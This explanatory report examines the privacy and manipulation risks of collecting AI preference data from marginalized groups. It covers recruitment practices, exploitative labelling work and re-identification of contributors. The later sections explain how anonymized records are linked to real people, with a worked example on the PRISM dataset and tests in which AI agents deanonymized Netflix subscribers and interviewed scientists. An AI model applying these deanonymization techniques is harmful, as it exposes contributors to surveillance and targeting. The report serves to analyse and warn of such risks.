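# Surveillance and manipulation risks of collecting AI preference data from vulnerable groups

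## Why developers want this data and what the worry is

AI preference data records what people think of an AI model's answers through their choices between two answers, their scores and their written comments. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use this data to train their models to give answers people like. A contributor is anyone whose ratings, choices, comments or interview answers a developer or researcher collects to shape or study a model.

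Many researchers want developers to collect preference data from marginalized communities too, because a model that learns from a narrow group of people tends to reflect that group's values. But a file showing what a community's members value, and what offends or reassures them, could also help an authority watch the community or a company sell to it.

### How human feedback trains a model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a three-step recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first show a language model many questions with good answers, until it responds to a question instead of merely continuing the text. Next, contributors compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will pick. Finally, the main model writes many answers, the reward model scores them,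 and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It gives each answer a score, r, and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

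P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, the predicted chance that a contributor picks A is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 7.39 / 10.11, which is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices contributors made more probable. The scores shift more if the contributor picks B, because the model gave B only a 27% chance.

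If ten contributors compare the same two answers, and eight choose A and two choose B, the best fit is an 80% predicted probability that a contributor prefers A. This requires A's score to exceed B's by about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4). The two dissenters' choices affect the scores only by making this gap somewhat smaller. The main model is then trained to earn higher scores, so it learns to lean towards A for everybody, including people like the two who wanted B. Developers usually limit how far this training can move the model from its starting point, so B need not disappear. Still, if nobody had asked the two dissenters, the gap would have been wider and the pull towards A stronger.

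A preference record usually contains more than this calculation needs, so the stored file can reveal much more than the signal used in training. It holds the prompt, the candidate answers and the contributor's choice or score, often with comments and a profile of the contributor. An early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces let contributors add notes and rate the whole conversation. Some early projects also collected preferences on an eight-point scale, then recorded only which answer was preferred before training.

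AI models now supply much of the feedback that people once gave, at far lower cost. But according to Lambert, leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert lists several unsettled questions, including who the contributors are, how many people it takes to represent a population, and whether disagreement among them is noise or signal.

### Pluralistic alignment

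Pluralistic alignment means treating that disagreement as useful information and training or steering models to reflect the differing values of many groups instead of one averaged preference. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of it, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

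- Overton pluralism shows the range of reasonable views. The model explains the case for expanding broadly, for expanding with exemptions and for keeping current access. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the span of opinions that a public finds acceptable.)
- Steerable pluralism follows a stated perspective. Told to put people with limited mobility first, the model answers consistently from that priority.
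- Distributional pluralism matches a population. If 50% of residents favour broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model gives those answers in those proportions.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that each form can go wrong. A badly chosen range of views produces false balance. Steering towards a broadly defined group can stereotype its members. Matching a population means that a small community's view appears rarely, and that a harmful opinion appears often if many people hold it.

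The choice of population matters as much as the form. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses the two groups still correctly predicts 50% overall, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group. To catch that error, a developer has to know which group each judgement came from. For narrower groups, such as people of one age, gender and religion, developers must record more attributes and have fewer respondents in each group. Having fewer respondents makes the estimates less reliable and each respondent easier to identify.

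### The case for collecting from marginalized communities

A model trained without data from one community still reflects the preferences of others. In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) argue that alignment always targets some group, whether or not the developer names it, and that this group is usually narrow. They cite OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which conceded that no system can match everyone's preferences and that the model embodied those of its researchers and labellers. They also note that Anthropic has acknowledged the "outsized role" of developers in choosing its models' principles. A model's default values are therefore those of the majority of people the developer happened to ask, who may be a small minority of its users.

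For everyone else, Peter and Devlin describe three kinds of damage. A model may use demeaning terms for a group, reduce it to a rigid stereotype, or omit its perspective, for instance from accounts of history. There is fairly broad evidence that models lean one way. Sorensen and colleagues cite several studies in which language models skewed male, White, American, liberal and wealthy. They also report initial experiments in which standard alignment narrowed the range of a model's answers. The Community Alignment project, a study of 15,000 people in five countries, found that the answers of 21 leading models varied far less than people's preferences did.

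In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when developers widen the pool of raters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online research platform. Each participant read five exchanges on gender-related topics, with replies from a model that lacked safety filtering, and rated every reply on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same reply disagreed about 85% of the time.

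Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. Ali and colleagues report that men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness and 58% higher on sensitivity than White participants did. Conservatives rated replies about 27% higher than liberals did on emotional awareness and 27.9% higher on sensitivity (the paper's abstract mistakenly gives the second figure for emotional awareness). These percentages are differences in odds, so the gaps in how many people agreed are smaller. If half of White participants agreed that a reply was emotionally aware, 44% higher odds would mean that about 59% of comparable Black participants agreed. The sample included only 138 Black participants, and only 18 people who gave their pronouns as they/them, which is too few to say much about that group.

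The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on different portions of the ratings. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than models trained on men's, by 3.5 percentage points. Models trained on ratings from liberal or White participants scored nearly 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservative or Black participants. This difference doesn't show that White or liberal feedback is better, because another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring and may have applied a standard of emotional awareness closer to some groups' than to others'. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with it 85% of the time, but nobody checked its scores against each group's own standard. The result does support the conclusion that the choice of contributors changes the model by a small and measurable amount.

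How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 relative to an untuned model, while taking the majority vote for each reply reduced it by 0.158, which makes keeping every rating about 53% more effective. Using only the replies on which all raters agreed reduced toxicity by just 0.039, though this method also discarded most of the data and may have done worse because it had too few examples. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, with a reduction of 0.229. The finding is therefore mainly evidence against majority voting. It also matters for privacy, because neither keeping every rating nor averaging them requires knowing who gave which rating. The researchers needed demographic profiles to compare groups, but they could have avoided outvoting dissenters without them.

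A community that hands over its records may also get less say over the model than advocates of collection hope. Peter and Devlin looked at several projects that gathered wider feedback and concluded that all of them consulted people without giving them influence over the final model. In one, about 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for an Anthropic model. Anthropic acknowledged that the public's list overlapped little with its own, and it adopted one publicly voted principle in its later models.

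### Legibility

To serve a community and check that its model does so, a developer needs records that link judgements to that community. This need supports the case for inclusion, but the same records also make the community legible, meaning that an outside institution can use them to identify and classify its members and predict their behaviour.

The political scientist James C. Scott explains the idea in Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), which draws on his book *Seeing Like a State*. In Connecticut, people in Durham call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names are clear to locals, but an ambulance dispatcher has several Durham Roads to choose from, so the state calls it Route 77. Surnames have a similar history. Most Europeans had no permanent family name until at least the fourteenth century, and states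 imposed them to tax, conscript and register people. When Florence tried to list its inhabitants and their wealth in 1427, many Tuscans understood the purpose and were slow to cooperate, and the census failed.

Scott's examples show that the same practice can both help and harm people. Officials in North America imposed fixed English-style surnames on Indigenous peoples. In the United States, this accompanied property deeds and the seizure of most tribal land; among the Inuit in Canada, it accompanied the work of welfare and health agencies. Scott argues that a state needs the same kind of simplified picture of its population to pay a disability benefit as to watch its political enemies, and that large companies simplify people in the same way when it is profitable. In a reply published with the essay in Cato Unbound, the economist Brad DeLong argued that a state cannot protect people it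 cannot see, but granted that a society the state can see is also exposed to it.

Preference data closely fits Scott's account in one respect. He observes that an outsider facing a closed community depends on a local guide who is willing to share what they know. Contributors act as such guides, and a reward model that learns from them makes their guidance available to whoever holds the model, long after they stop contributing. The concern is clearest with steerable pluralism, because a model that faithfully answers as a given community would can also be used to predict that community. The comparison has limits. Unlike the Florentines, contributors usually sign up and get paid, and a few hundred ratings of chatbot answers reveal far less than a land register. How much the records expose depends on what they contain and who can get them.

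### Surveillance, targeting and manipulation

"Exposure" covers several different harms, and a safeguard against one may not protect against another. To tell these harms apart, suppose a developer pays members of a small religious minority to rate answers about marriage, medicine and the police.

Surveillance means identifying or watching people. For example, an official could obtain the preference data, work out that one contributor is a particular woman in a particular town, and read what she wrote about the police.

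Targeting means singling people out for particular treatment. For example, a landlord's screening software could learn from preference data how members of a minority group tend to write, then reject applicants who write that way, even though most of them never rated any AI responses.

Manipulation means influencing people in ways that bypass their judgement. For example, a seller of worthless remedies might notice that contributors trust medical advice more when it comes in the voice of an older relative, and write advertisements in that voice.

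Deleting names from the file would hinder the official but not the landlord or the seller, who need to know only what the group is like. Manipulation is also the hardest of the three to distinguish from good service. A clinic could use the same finding about older relatives to write a leaflet that patients will read. A message is good service if it gives readers something they can weigh for themselves, and manipulation if it works only while they do not see how it is influencing them.

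### Who counts as vulnerable

A group is vulnerable if exposure or pressure would harm its members more than most people, or if they have little power to refuse either. The harm from exposure depends on who might see the data. A gay man's ratings of answers about relationships could lead to his arrest in one country but carry little danger in another. The power to refuse depends on the contributor's terms with the collector, and feedback work can itself make people vulnerable. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that annotators' judgements become the "human preferences" used in alignment, but the managers and clients above them often decide which values take priority. Peter and Devlin add that companies often outsource this work to marginalized groups in poor conditions, and that annotators under such pressure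 tend to give the answer they think the client wants. Contributors who do this still bear the risk of being on record, even though their answers don't express their own views.

The label "vulnerable" is open to dispute. It implies that a whole community is fragile, when the danger comes from its circumstances, such as a hostile government or a one-sided contract. It also hides differences within the group. In the study by Ali and colleagues, raters of the same ethnicity or political leaning agreed only modestly about toxicity, and members of a community may also disagree about risk. A developer can cite vulnerability as a reason to exclude a community, which protects its members from the risks of being recorded but leaves other people's values as the default. Some communities decide for themselves not to take part, which doesn't fit a word that suggests they cannot look after themselves.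 These objections count against applying the label to a fixed list of peoples. They are weaker when "vulnerable" describes a group's position in one particular data collection, where particular people might misuse the data.

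## How contributors are recruited in practice

The recruiter decides who hears about feedback work, what it pays and how much personal information is recorded before contributors rate any answers. AI developers and researchers mostly find contributors through crowdwork platforms, survey panels, data-labelling vendors, their own products or community organisations. Each route misses different people, and a different organisation holds the list of participants in each case.

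### Crowdwork platforms

Crowdwork platforms are online marketplaces where people sign up to do short paid tasks. Amazon Mechanical Turk is one of the oldest, and Prolific specialises in research studies. The platform handles payment, and researchers usually see an ID code instead of a name.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific to talk to 21 AI models and rate the replies. It asked participants to discuss their own values in some conversations and, in others, something that people in their community or country disagree about. PRISM therefore holds people's views on subjects such as religion, abortion and immigration, along with a profile of each participant.

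The researchers paid £9 an hour, and the task took 70 minutes on average, so participants typically earned about £10.50. The hourly rate was slightly below Britain's minimum wage for most adults at the time, though the minimum wage doesn't cover self-employed crowdworkers. In a poorer country the same sum could be a good day's pay, so a participant there would have a stronger reason to answer a question they would rather skip.

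To widen the pool, Kirk and colleagues recruited samples in the UK and the US that roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 separate studies in other countries, with quotas to stop any region from dominating. The participants were born in 75 countries, but they all spoke English, and the sample still skewed White, Western and educated. The researchers could only recruit people who had already joined Prolific, and most of its workers outside the UK and the US live in Europe and North America.

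### Screening questions and the register behind them

Prolific asks its workers about themselves and lets researchers filter by their answers. A researcher who wants to hear from migrants selects the relevant filter, and Prolific offers the study only to workers whose stored answers match. The platform must therefore collect the answers in advance and keep them between studies. There are filters for religion, health, migration status and sexuality, so someone with full access could list the platform's Muslim, gay, foreign-born or chronically ill workers. The stored answers can also be wrong. Kirk and colleagues found participants from countries where they had run no study, and suggest outdated or incorrect Prolific details as one reason.

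Researchers also learn something about everyone who passes a recruitment filter, even if they never ask about it in the study. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) includes the filters used to find people with experience of immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality. The religion filter selected members of minority faiths such as Buddhism, Hinduism and Islam, so passing it revealed that a person belonged to one. The gender and sexuality filter revealed much less, because it admitted all women as well as anyone who was gay, bisexual, asexual or non-binary. Being in the comparison group revealed more, because it was limited to heterosexual men.

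Such a register arguably protects privacy, because without it a researcher looking for 50 people from a small religious minority might have to ask thousands of strangers about their faith, and every research team would build its own list. Workers can also decline to answer profile questions, though they then miss the paid studies that depend on those answers.

### What lived experience added

Munir and colleagues also tested the effect of this kind of recruitment. They hired 104 people in the United States and Canada at 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour. Half had direct experience of the topic they would judge, and the filters selected the other half for having none. Each person rated the harm of ten short posts on a five-point scale. The posts looked like ordinary opinion but echoed hostile rhetoric that members of the targeted group might recognise.

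People with lived experience found the posts more relevant to their own identity (3.38 out of 5, compared with 2.97 for the others), but the two groups' harm ratings were not detectably different. Their reasons differed more clearly. The researchers analysed 240 written explanations from 24 participants. Among those who rated the posts without any preparation, people with lived experience drew on their own background in 36.7% of explanations, compared with 10% for people without it. A developer that kept only the scores would have gained little from screening people by faith or sexuality. However, the study was small, and opposing ratings from people with similar backgrounds can cancel out in an average.

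Sixty of the participants first had a short conversation with an AI interviewer about their experiences. They rated the posts as more harmful than people who had no interview did (3.12 against 2.78), and they disagreed more with one another. The effect was larger among people recruited for their lack of lived experience. After the interview, these people rated the posts' relevance to themselves about the same as people with lived experience who had no interview.

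This result suggests that a researcher could ask everyone to reflect on their own life instead of using sensitive filters, but the interview collects far more than a filter does. The interviewer steers the conversation through seven areas, including race, disability and sexuality, and is instructed never to name them. A language model then turns the conversation into a first-person story. The stories averaged 174 words, and several participants disclosed discrimination, insecure immigration status or religious hostility. Munir and colleagues removed Prolific IDs from the released data and say they review the stories for identifying details before publication. They also suggest that a platform could interview each worker once per topic and reuse the story in later tasks. This would save time, but the platform would hold its workers' life stories as well as their answers to screening questions.

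### Survey panels and public surveys

Polling companies such as YouGov keep panels of people who have agreed to answer surveys, usually for points or small payments. The companies store a profile of each member so that they can draw samples that resemble a whole population. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used YouGov to survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and on race in the United States. Participants read everything in a local language, so the survey reached people whom PRISM's English requirement excluded. The researchers, most of them at Meta, then released the Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the same five countries.

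Representative samples contain few members of small communities. Kirk and colleagues needed at least 300 people for each of their census-matched samples. A sample of 300 would include, on average, three members of a community that makes up 1% of the population, with about a 5% chance of including none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). To hear from 100 members, a developer would need a sample of about 10,000 people or a filter that selects the community's members directly. Efforts to include small groups therefore often depend on a register of sensitive traits.

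A model may learn little even from well-chosen contributors if the answers they choose between are all alike. Zhang and colleagues found that four answers sampled from a model in the usual way included one reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time, so contributors who wanted such an answer could rarely choose it. Models trained with standard methods couldn't learn these preferences even from PRISM's answers, which came from 21 models. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, 60% of the sets included a traditional one. A developer that skips this step may expose members of a religious minority to the risks of being recorded without learning what they want.

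OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a public survey the company ran that year. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. They had to read English but could write in their native language. The announcement doesn't name a recruiter or a rate of pay. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It then adopted some changes and published the data.

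OpenAI researchers then turned the participants' written criteria for a good answer into a second dataset. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the full version keeps conflicting views, while the core version keeps at most four highly rated and compatible criteria for each question. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, only the full version includes a request for relevant Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views in the pool. Minority contributors can therefore remain in the published data without influencing the core version, which developers would find easiest to use.

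To test the criteria, the researchers invited the original participants back. The 685 who returned saw only conversations they had rated the first time, which required keeping a link between each person and their earlier answers. The researchers also recruited 297 new people from 31 countries.

### Data-labelling vendors

Developers also hire companies such as Scale AI to supply workers, or find freelancers through marketplaces such as Upwork. These firms pay contributors and often manage their work, so they tend to know them by name.

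The best-documented contributor pools are several years old. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documentation for six families of AI models. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI. Of these, 53% were Southeast Asian and 17% were American. Three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had a degree. Anthropic's early contributors all lived in the United States and came mainly from Mechanical Turk, with others from Upwork. About 68% were White, 10% identified as LGBTQ+, and more than 70% had a degree.

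The companies also selected people differently. OpenAI favoured applicants who agreed with its researchers about which content was sensitive and which answers were better. Selecting for agreement makes the labels more consistent, but it can exclude the dissenters whom pluralistic alignment is supposed to include. Anthropic did not filter workers by agreement and largely let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping to get more diverse data.

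Later documentation gives much less detail about the workers. Chalkidis found no information about how OpenAI chose its labellers for GPT-4 or later models. In its Claude 3 documentation, Anthropic said only that several "data work platforms" were responsible for engaging and managing its workers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many people from marginalized communities helped shape these models, or on what terms.

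### A product's own users

A company with a popular chatbot can also ask its users directly. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on 80,508 interviews that a version of its Claude model conducted during one week in December 2025. Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account and heard from people in 159 countries, speaking 70 languages. The published account does not mention paying participants.

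Nearly half of the interviewees lived in North America (about 23,000) or Western Europe (about 15,000), while only about 2,000 lived in Sub-Saharan Africa. Anthropic notes that its users are probably early adopters with a favourable view of new technology. Recruiting through Claude also misses anyone who cannot use it or chooses not to.

Many vulnerable people volunteered for Anthropic's interviews, although the company didn't set out to recruit them. The people quoted in the published results include a person living in a homeless shelter, a Ukrainian soldier who had been close to death, and a bereaved woman who had no friends or family to confide in. Each volunteered details that a screening questionnaire probably wouldn't have asked for. Anthropic removed identifying information before its researchers analysed the interviews, and checked the quotations again by hand before publishing them.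 But a company that recruits its own users already has their accounts, and may also hold their past conversations.

### Community organisations

A developer can instead ask a disability charity, a tribal council or an LGBTQ+ centre to find contributors. This can reach people who have never joined a platform or would distrust a stranger's advertisement. Munir and colleagues cite two recent projects that worked closely with the people concerned. In one, people who stutter helped design guidelines for labelling stuttered speech. In the other, transgender and nonbinary people labelled a dataset for detecting transphobia online.

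The developer and the organisation agree on payment, which may go to the organisation, the contributors or both. A local organisation can negotiate terms that an individual crowdworker could not. It can also keep the contact list and give the developer codes instead of names. But that list may be more dangerous than a platform's profiles, because everyone on it belongs to the community and may live nearby. The organisation's leaders also influence who takes part, and may pass over members who disagree with them.

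### How the pools compare

The number of contributors says little about how much each one disclosed.

| Collection | People | Language | What each person gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, as described by Chalkidis | About 40 | English | Scores and rankings for sets of four to nine answers |
| PRISM (Kirk and colleagues) | 1,500 | English | A survey, a self-description and about five rated conversations |
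| Survey by Zhang and colleagues | 15,000 | Local languages | Choices among four answers to each of 20 prompts |
| Collective alignment (OpenAI) | About 1,000 | English to read, any language to write | Rankings and explanations for 5 to 20 prompts |
| User interviews (Anthropic) | 80,508 | 70 languages | An open-ended interview with follow-up questions |

In-depth interviews used to require a trained interviewer for every conversation, which limited how many people a study could include. AI interviewers remove that limit, and the largest collection in the table is also among the most personal.

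### What researchers report about their annotators

Papers often omit details that readers need to judge a pool of contributors. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks (jobs in which people label, rate or write text for research) from 1,603 papers at major language-technology venues between 2018 and 2025. They used an AI model to extract the details after checking that it matched expert-agreed labels about 80% of the time.

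The papers reported recruitment for 90.4% of tasks, but a paper counted even if it gave only a broad source, such as crowdworkers or the authors themselves, without naming the platform. Papers gave no information about pay for 44% of tasks and stated a specific rate for only 28%. They reported annotators' gender for 6%, age for 5% and country of origin for 2%. The share of tasks with no information about pay fell from 62.5% between 2018 and 2021 to 36.7% between 2022 and 2025. Reporting may be worse in the wider literature, because the sample favoured papers that mention human annotation in their title or abstract.

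Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers on subjective topics such as hate speech report annotators' age, gender, country of residence, country of origin and political orientation where relevant. Readers need these details to check whether a dataset is as diverse as described and whether its labels reflect one group's outlook. But the details can also reveal who the annotators are. As an example of thorough reporting, Kunilovskaya and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Haber and colleagues, who hired 14 annotators through Upwork. The quoted passage gives the annotators' nationalities, ages, genders and languages, and lists several ethnic identities each held by only one annotator. A colleague or relative who knew that someone had worked on the project could probably identify that person from the passage.

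The passage gives separate totals, so it doesn't reveal which age goes with which ethnicity. A dataset with one row per annotator would show that, and would also link each person to every label they gave. Researchers can reduce the risk by merging small categories, but this hides the small groups, which are often the reason for collecting the details. Kunilovskaya and colleagues acknowledge the problem and warn that researchers should not respond to calls for better reporting by collecting sensitive data when it is unnecessary or unsafe. Leaving details out of a paper only partly protects contributors, since the researchers or the platform may still keep those details on file.

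### Recruitment that exploits need

Some recruiters have found workers among people whose need for money made the work hard to refuse. Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* in 2023 that Sama, an outsourcing company, paid workers in Kenya between about $1.32 and $2 an hour to label text for OpenAI. Some passages described child sexual abuse, murder and torture in detail. OpenAI wanted the labels for a tool that would detect such material and help keep it out of ChatGPT. In 2022, Karen Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández reported in *MIT Technology Review* that labelling companies found cheap workers in Venezuela during its economic collapse, when many educated people urgently needed foreign income. Much of that work involved marking objects in images for self-driving cars.

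Other recruiters have turned to people with even fewer alternatives. Phil Jones wrote in *Rest of World* in 2021 about refugees in Kenya and Lebanon who did small data tasks for technology companies. In 2023, Morgan Meaker reported in *WIRED* on a women's prison in Finland where inmates earned €1.54 an hour answering questions about short texts. The answers helped train a start-up's search tool for the construction industry. Prison officials presented the work as preparation for digital jobs.

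Most of this work reveals less about workers' beliefs than preference collection does. A Venezuelan worker who draws boxes around pedestrians discloses almost nothing about her beliefs. The Kenyan workers helped make a chatbot safer by sorting passages into set categories, and they were not asked which answers they preferred. The main harms to them were low pay and exposure to disturbing text.

Recruiters find and manage people for preference work and image labelling in similar ways. Scale AI, which supplied some of InstructGPT's contractors, also ran labelling work in Venezuela through its Remotasks platform. A vendor can move the same workers from labelling images to comparing AI responses, and those who depend on the income are in a weak position to object when the questions become personal.

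In 2019, the *New York Daily News* reported that contractors collecting face scans for Google had been told to seek out people with darker skin, and that in Atlanta they approached homeless people. They offered $5 gift cards, and some contractors said managers had told them to hide that they were recording faces. Google said it wanted its phone-unlocking feature to work for people of all skin tones, and it suspended the project after the report. The goal was reasonable, since a feature that fails for Black users harms them, but the recruiters treated the people they needed as an easy source of data. A face scan identifies a person more directly than a set of preference ratings does, but a developer under pressure to fill a quota of marginalized contributors could take the same shortcuts.

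Fair pay would fix part of this, and refusing to hire poor people would only cost them income. But better pay doesn't make a preference record less revealing. A well-paid contributor on Prolific may have her faith and sexuality on file alongside her opinions, while a badly paid worker who labels street scenes may have little more on file than a name and a payment account.

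## How people can be identified in a released dataset

Researchers usually remove contributors' names before publishing preference data. This stops a casual reader from looking somebody up, but the remaining details may still fit only one person. Linking a record without a name to a particular person is called re-identification.

### How re-identification works

Re-identification usually takes four steps.

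1. The publisher deletes names, email addresses and other direct identifiers, and gives each contributor a code that keeps their records together.
2. Quasi-identifiers remain in the file. A quasi-identifier is a detail that names nobody alone but can single out a person when combined with others, such as age, birthplace or occupation.
3. Someone who wants to identify a contributor finds an outside source that connects some of the same details to a name. The source could be an electoral roll, a LinkedIn profile or their own memory of a neighbour.
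4. They compare the two. If one record fits one named person and nobody else, they have a match, and the contributor's code leads them to everything else that person said.

K-anonymity, which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney helped to develop, is a common measure of the risk of identification. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record has the same combination of quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 other records. If k is 5, anyone who looks up a contributor by those details finds at least five records and cannot tell which one is hers. If k is 1, at least one contributor has a combination nobody else shares. Publishers can raise k by deleting unusual records or by making details vaguer, such as by giving an age band instead of a birth date.

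K-anonymity can fail to protect contributors even when k is high. If all five contributors who match a woman's details wrote that they distrust the police, a reader learns her view without knowing which record is hers. The publisher also has to guess in advance which details an outsider might know. Free text is even harder to make k-anonymous, because few people describe themselves in the same words.

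### A worked example

The PRISM dataset, which Kirk and colleagues collected from 1,500 Prolific workers, shows how quickly the number of people who fit a description can fall as details are added. Its survey file has one row per participant, including age, gender, ethnicity, religion, country of birth and country of residence. The paper gives totals for each of these, so readers can estimate the size of a group without looking at anyone's row.

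Helen and Amina are invented British women, both aged 35 to 44. Helen is White and not religious, and Amina is Asian and Muslim. In the table, each number after the first is the number above it multiplied by the share of all participants with the new trait. For example, 15.8% of participants were aged 35 to 44, and 15.8% of 718 women is about 113.

| What an outsider knows | Participants like Helen | Participants like Amina |
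|---|---|---|
| Took part in PRISM | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Is a woman | 718 | 718 |
| Is aged 35 to 44 | 113 | 113 |
| Religion | 58 | 2.3 |
| Ethnicity | 37 | 0.15 |
| Was born in the UK | 7 | 0.03 |

An estimate far below one means the dataset probably contains nobody with that combination. If Amina did take part, she would probably be the only match.

The last two figures for Amina are too low because the calculation treats the traits as unrelated. A Muslim participant is more likely to be Asian than a participant chosen at random. But even if every Muslim woman of her age in PRISM were Asian and born in Britain, the estimate would be only about two.

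Amina is easier to identify than Helen mainly because of her religion. PRISM has 762 non-religious participants and 31 Muslims, so learning Helen's religion roughly halves the group she could belong to, while learning Amina's cuts hers almost fifty-fold. Members of small minorities are easier to identify because a rare trait rules out more people. Helen is still at risk, because an outsider who knew that she worked part-time, as about 18% of participants did, could reduce her group from seven to about one.

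Country of residence adds little for either woman, since 88% of PRISM's participants lived where they were born. It reveals more about the 179 who had moved, because few of them would share both a country of birth and a country of residence. Birthplace alone singles out some participants. The published table lists more than 20 countries in which only one participant was born, so the dataset's k is 1 for that detail.

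The file also includes participants' descriptions of their ethnicity and religion in their own words, alongside the broad categories Kirk and colleagues used for their analysis. There are 264 different descriptions of ethnicity and 137 of religion. Participants also wrote a short account of their values and what matters to them. If Amina wrote that she fosters children and runs a food bank at her mosque, probably no other row would match her.

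If Amina is the only match in the file, someone who already knows that she took part, such as a flatmate who saw her doing the task, could identify her. A stranger wouldn't know which of Britain's many thousands of Muslim women of her age had signed up, so they could identify her only if her self-description fit just one person in the country.

### What PRISM's privacy check looked for

Kirk and colleagues asked participants not to give their name, address or email. They then ran software over all 106,554 texts in the dataset to find phone numbers and email addresses. The software flagged 1,111 texts. The researchers read the 167 that participants had written and found no personal information. They did not check the other 944, which AI models had written.

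This check can detect an email address that a contributor pastes in, but it would not flag Amina's food bank. The researchers took other precautions, including terms of use that forbid attempts to identify anyone, but they say the risk remains.

A successful match would also expose the participant's conversations, because their code links the survey row to them. Some of these conversations deal with workplace disputes or intimate relationships. The file also records when each conversation ended, to the second, so a colleague who remembers when somebody was doing a survey at their desk could use that time as another quasi-identifier.

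### The Netflix precedent

Ratings can identify people even without a profile. In 2006, Netflix published film ratings from nearly half a million subscribers, with their names removed, for a competition to improve its recommendations. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could link some of these records to public profiles on the film site IMDb, where people rate films under names or usernames. Their method looked for a subscriber whose ratings and dates resembled those on a public profile. It gave more weight to obscure films, since thousands of people have rated any blockbuster, and it accepted a match only if the best candidate fit clearly better than the next.

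That attack took expertise and purpose-built software. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether AI agents could do the same from plain instructions. (An AI agent is a model that can carry out a series of actions, such as running code or searching the web.) They gave each agent the Netflix records of 1,000 subscribers and a few ratings from one of them, with some of the stars and dates in those ratings altered to imitate imperfect knowledge. With two ratings, GPT-5 picked the right subscriber 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the older method and 53% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, every method was right at least 97% of the time. The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the right person was always among the 1,000.

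Preference ratings are harder to link to a person than film ratings. Many people rate the same films on public websites, but hardly anyone publishes their scores for a chatbot's answers, so an outsider has little to compare the dataset's ratings with. The prompts, comments and self-descriptions in a preference dataset are easier to link to a person, because people discuss the same subjects elsewhere under their own names.

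### AI agents and published interviews

Most of the recent evidence about free text comes from interviews that Anthropic (2025) published in December, which are separate from the company's 80,508 interviews with Claude users. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,250 people, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs, for 10 to 15 minutes each about how they used AI at work. Anthropic found the participants through crowdwork platforms and released the transcripts after removing some identifying details.

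In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the scientists' interviews, 24 of which described published work. An AI agent with web search looked for matching publications, and Li compared the most likely ones with the transcripts by hand. Six interviews matched a specific publication. Some of these publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the search to that group. Each attempt cost less than 50 US cents and took about four minutes.

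The six matches are a quarter of the interviews Li tried to match, but only about 5% of all the interviews with scientists. Nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the matches, because the true identities are not public. Li's evidence is still fairly strong, since the publications matched the interviews on methods, timelines and the make-up of the research team. In several cases, the scientist revealed the decisive details only when the AI interviewer asked follow-up questions. The interviews also contain things people might not want attached to their names, including doubts about their own technical skills and criticism of colleagues.

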